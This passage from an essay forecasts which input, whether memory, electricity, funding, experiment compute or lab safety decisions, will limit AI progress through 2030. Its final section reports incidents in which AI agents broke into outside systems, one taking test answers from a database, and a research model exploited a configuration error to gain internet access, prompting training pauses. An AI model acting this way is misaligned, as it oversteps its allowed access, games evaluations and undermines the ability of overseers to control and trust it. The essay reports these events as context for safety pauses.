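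Some rows are harder to compare than others. Cloud companies can borrow, so their operating cash understates the money available. The power figure covers all US data centres, and AI can take a growing share of that power. The row for practice tasks is the weakest because no public figures show how many good ones exist. Researchers also disagree about how far AI can relieve the shortage of good tasks. According to Transformer, sceptics think models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to create the data that would teach them about those settings.

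### If present trends continue to 2030

On current trends, the supply chain binds first, initially through memory and from about 2028 through electricity. Memory supply limits chip sales until the new factories open in 2027 and 2028. If chip sales then keep growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips will need about 90 gigawatts of power in 2028, up from the 50 gigawatts estimated earlier for 2027.

That would bring the world's AI data centres to nearly 200 gigawatts, twice what Epoch AI and EPRI projected for 2030. The total would reach about 650 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If the United States kept its present share, its AI chips at full load would use nearly as much power as the country generated on average in 2023 (477 gigawatts).

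The trend in chips can't last until 2030 unless power grows far faster than it does now. If the power for new chips grew only as fast as US data centres did in 2026, and chips kept becoming 40 per cent more efficient each year, sales of computing power would still grow about 1.8-fold a year, so progress would keep much of the compute growth that drives it.

Companies could avoid a power shortage by spending more. The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a large training run would cost about 40 per cent as much as its chips, and that a company willing to pay for new power stations could expand its supply within three to five years. A company that decided at the end of 2026 would get the power between 2029 and 2031. A shortage in 2028 would therefore be hard to avoid, but whether there is one in 2030 depends on decisions that companies can still make.

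Funding is the next limit. The cloud companies would have to spend about $7 trillion in 2030, and investors may refuse to fund them well before that. But even with the funding, there would be no electricity for the additional chips.

A laboratory's researchers would mostly experience this as a shortage of compute for experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI already had more experiments waiting than it had chips to run. The supply chain determines how quickly that shortage eases.

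### If research labour grows tenfold within months

Suppose AI suddenly does ten times as much research work as a laboratory's current staff and agents, on almost the same chips. New factories and power stations would take too long to build to make a difference. Compute for experiments is then the most likely binding constraint, but this depends on how well labour can replace compute.

The next table uses the earlier formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weights. The last two columns give the extra progress from 1 per cent more of each input after the tenfold increase. By definition, the binding constraint is the input with the larger gain.

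| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of progress | Gain from 1% more labour | Gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 0% | 1% |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 0.28% | 0.72% |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 3.2× | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 0.80% | 0.20% |

The two extremes are close to the contradictory estimates that Whitfill and Wu obtained from the same four laboratories. At 2.58, a laboratory would gain most from still more labour, and compute for experiments wouldn't bind. At exactly 1, labour and compute would bind equally if they had equal weight, but compute would bind first if it has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it.

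Even then the laboratory can't ignore its chips, because AI labour runs on them.

In his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives another reason to expect easy substitution. He argues that there may be several separate routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from tiny experiments, building better tools around existing models or having models generate their own training data. A laboratory needs only one route that uses little compute, whereas the usual formula treats research as a chain in which a missing input holds up everything. In the extreme case, he notes, unlimited AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though this would be absurdly impractical.

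The argument about routes is good, but a laboratory has to find out which route works, and that probably takes experiments too. The route also has to allow enough improvement. Better tools around a model, for example, might double its usefulness and then stop helping.

A constraint can bind without halting progress. Progress more than doubles at every elasticity in the table from 0.71 upwards, and the estimates move much further apart only if labour keeps growing.

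The binding constraint also depends on the time horizon. If the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes two and a half years to grow tenfold and catch up with the new labour, and it might never catch up if research labour kept growing. During the first months, the laboratory can only rent chips, move them from other work or use them better. Over the next year or two, it could benefit from data centres already under construction, so memory and electricity would matter most. With five years, someone could build new chip factories, and the question would be who pays for them.

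Data could still bind first if the new labour were good at writing code but poor at choosing what to study, because the tenfold increase would then apply to only part of the research.

### If investment stops growing in 2028

If the industry's spending stays at its 2028 level through 2029 and 2030, money is the binding constraint. Memory factories and power projects that companies ordered in 2026 and 2027 would be opening as demand levelled off, so the shortages of memory and power would ease.

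Compute would keep growing if spending stayed flat, because the same money would buy new chips every year and each generation provides more compute per dollar. On the trends used earlier, the world would have about 340 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. If spending then stayed flat and compute per dollar rose 1.4-fold a year, the total would reach about 630 million at the end of 2029 and a little over 1 billion at the end of 2030. The 2030 total would be roughly half of what continued spending growth would have given. The stock would still grow by 85 per cent in the first year, so many researchers might hardly notice the change.

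A laboratory could keep the slowdown from showing in its flagship models for longer. According to the essay on lead times, training runs can keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the laboratory's total compute slows, if it devotes a larger fraction of its chips to them. Those chips would come mostly from experiments or customers. New models would look on trend while research on the next generation's algorithms was already short of compute.

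How much this slows the feedback loop again depends on how easily AI labour can replace compute. If it can do so easily and the loop is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, software could keep improving at an accelerating rate. If the feedback strength is 0.56, as in the September calibration, each percentage point of efficiency growth lost to slower growth in chips and hiring eventually becomes a loss of about 2.3 points. A funding slowdown would then hurt progress more than one would expect from the spending figures.

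The date is the least certain part of this case. A fall in share prices could bring it forward to 2027, and revenue growth like that of early 2026 could delay it past 2030.

### Whether decisions bind first

People can also stop a training run when they have plenty of chips, data and money. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that in the immediate term "the limiters on progress will be around monitorability and alignment". Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, and alignment is how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. If he is right, safety decisions bind before any of the four inputs.

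OpenAI had already stopped some work twice. In July its agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took test answers from a database. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case. It reported great cost and delays to research. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The largest run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

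In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

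More stops of this kind are likely. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff must now pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about the model's behaviour is a false alarm.

After its agents also broke into outside systems, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it took the larger step of putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) attributes the delay to higher standards of security and alignment, not to any incident.

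Anthropic's pretraining delay was still in force on 3 December. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the delay, and the company will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

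OpenAI's decision to pause training in September was the binding constraint on the models it covered, because more chips would not have advanced them. The chips those models had been using may not have sat idle, since researchers had quickly reassigned most of the chips freed by the August restrictions on Astra. A decision that covers a few models slows the whole laboratory much less than it slows those models.

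The pauses have also been short compared with the supply shortages. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to having about 10 per cent less compute. If the memory shortage cut growth in chip sales to 1.5-fold a year, sales after two years would be 64 per cent below the trend. Six weeks matters more in the race between companies because, according to Amodei, the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

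A rule about how soon a laboratory may use a new model for research would affect the feedback loop more directly. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

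If each new model depends on the one before, a 14-day wait lengthens a three-month development cycle by about 15 per cent and a one-month cycle by nearly half. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four, however good the models are and however many chips a laboratory has. A rule requiring a short wait would therefore barely matter at today's pace, but it could become the binding constraint if research labour suddenly grew tenfold. Older models could still do research during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop.

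Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a self-improving Claude would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. The waits would then total 84 days, which is little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years.

Longer limits would need agreement or law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. One company can't do that alone, because its rivals can go ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough, but calls a complete stop infeasible and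 undesirable.

So far, government decisions have lasted longer than the laboratories' decisions, and they have taken effect through the supply chain. By late November, the Texas grid pause was nearly four months old, with no public sign of an end, and US limits on chip exports to China were in their fifth year.
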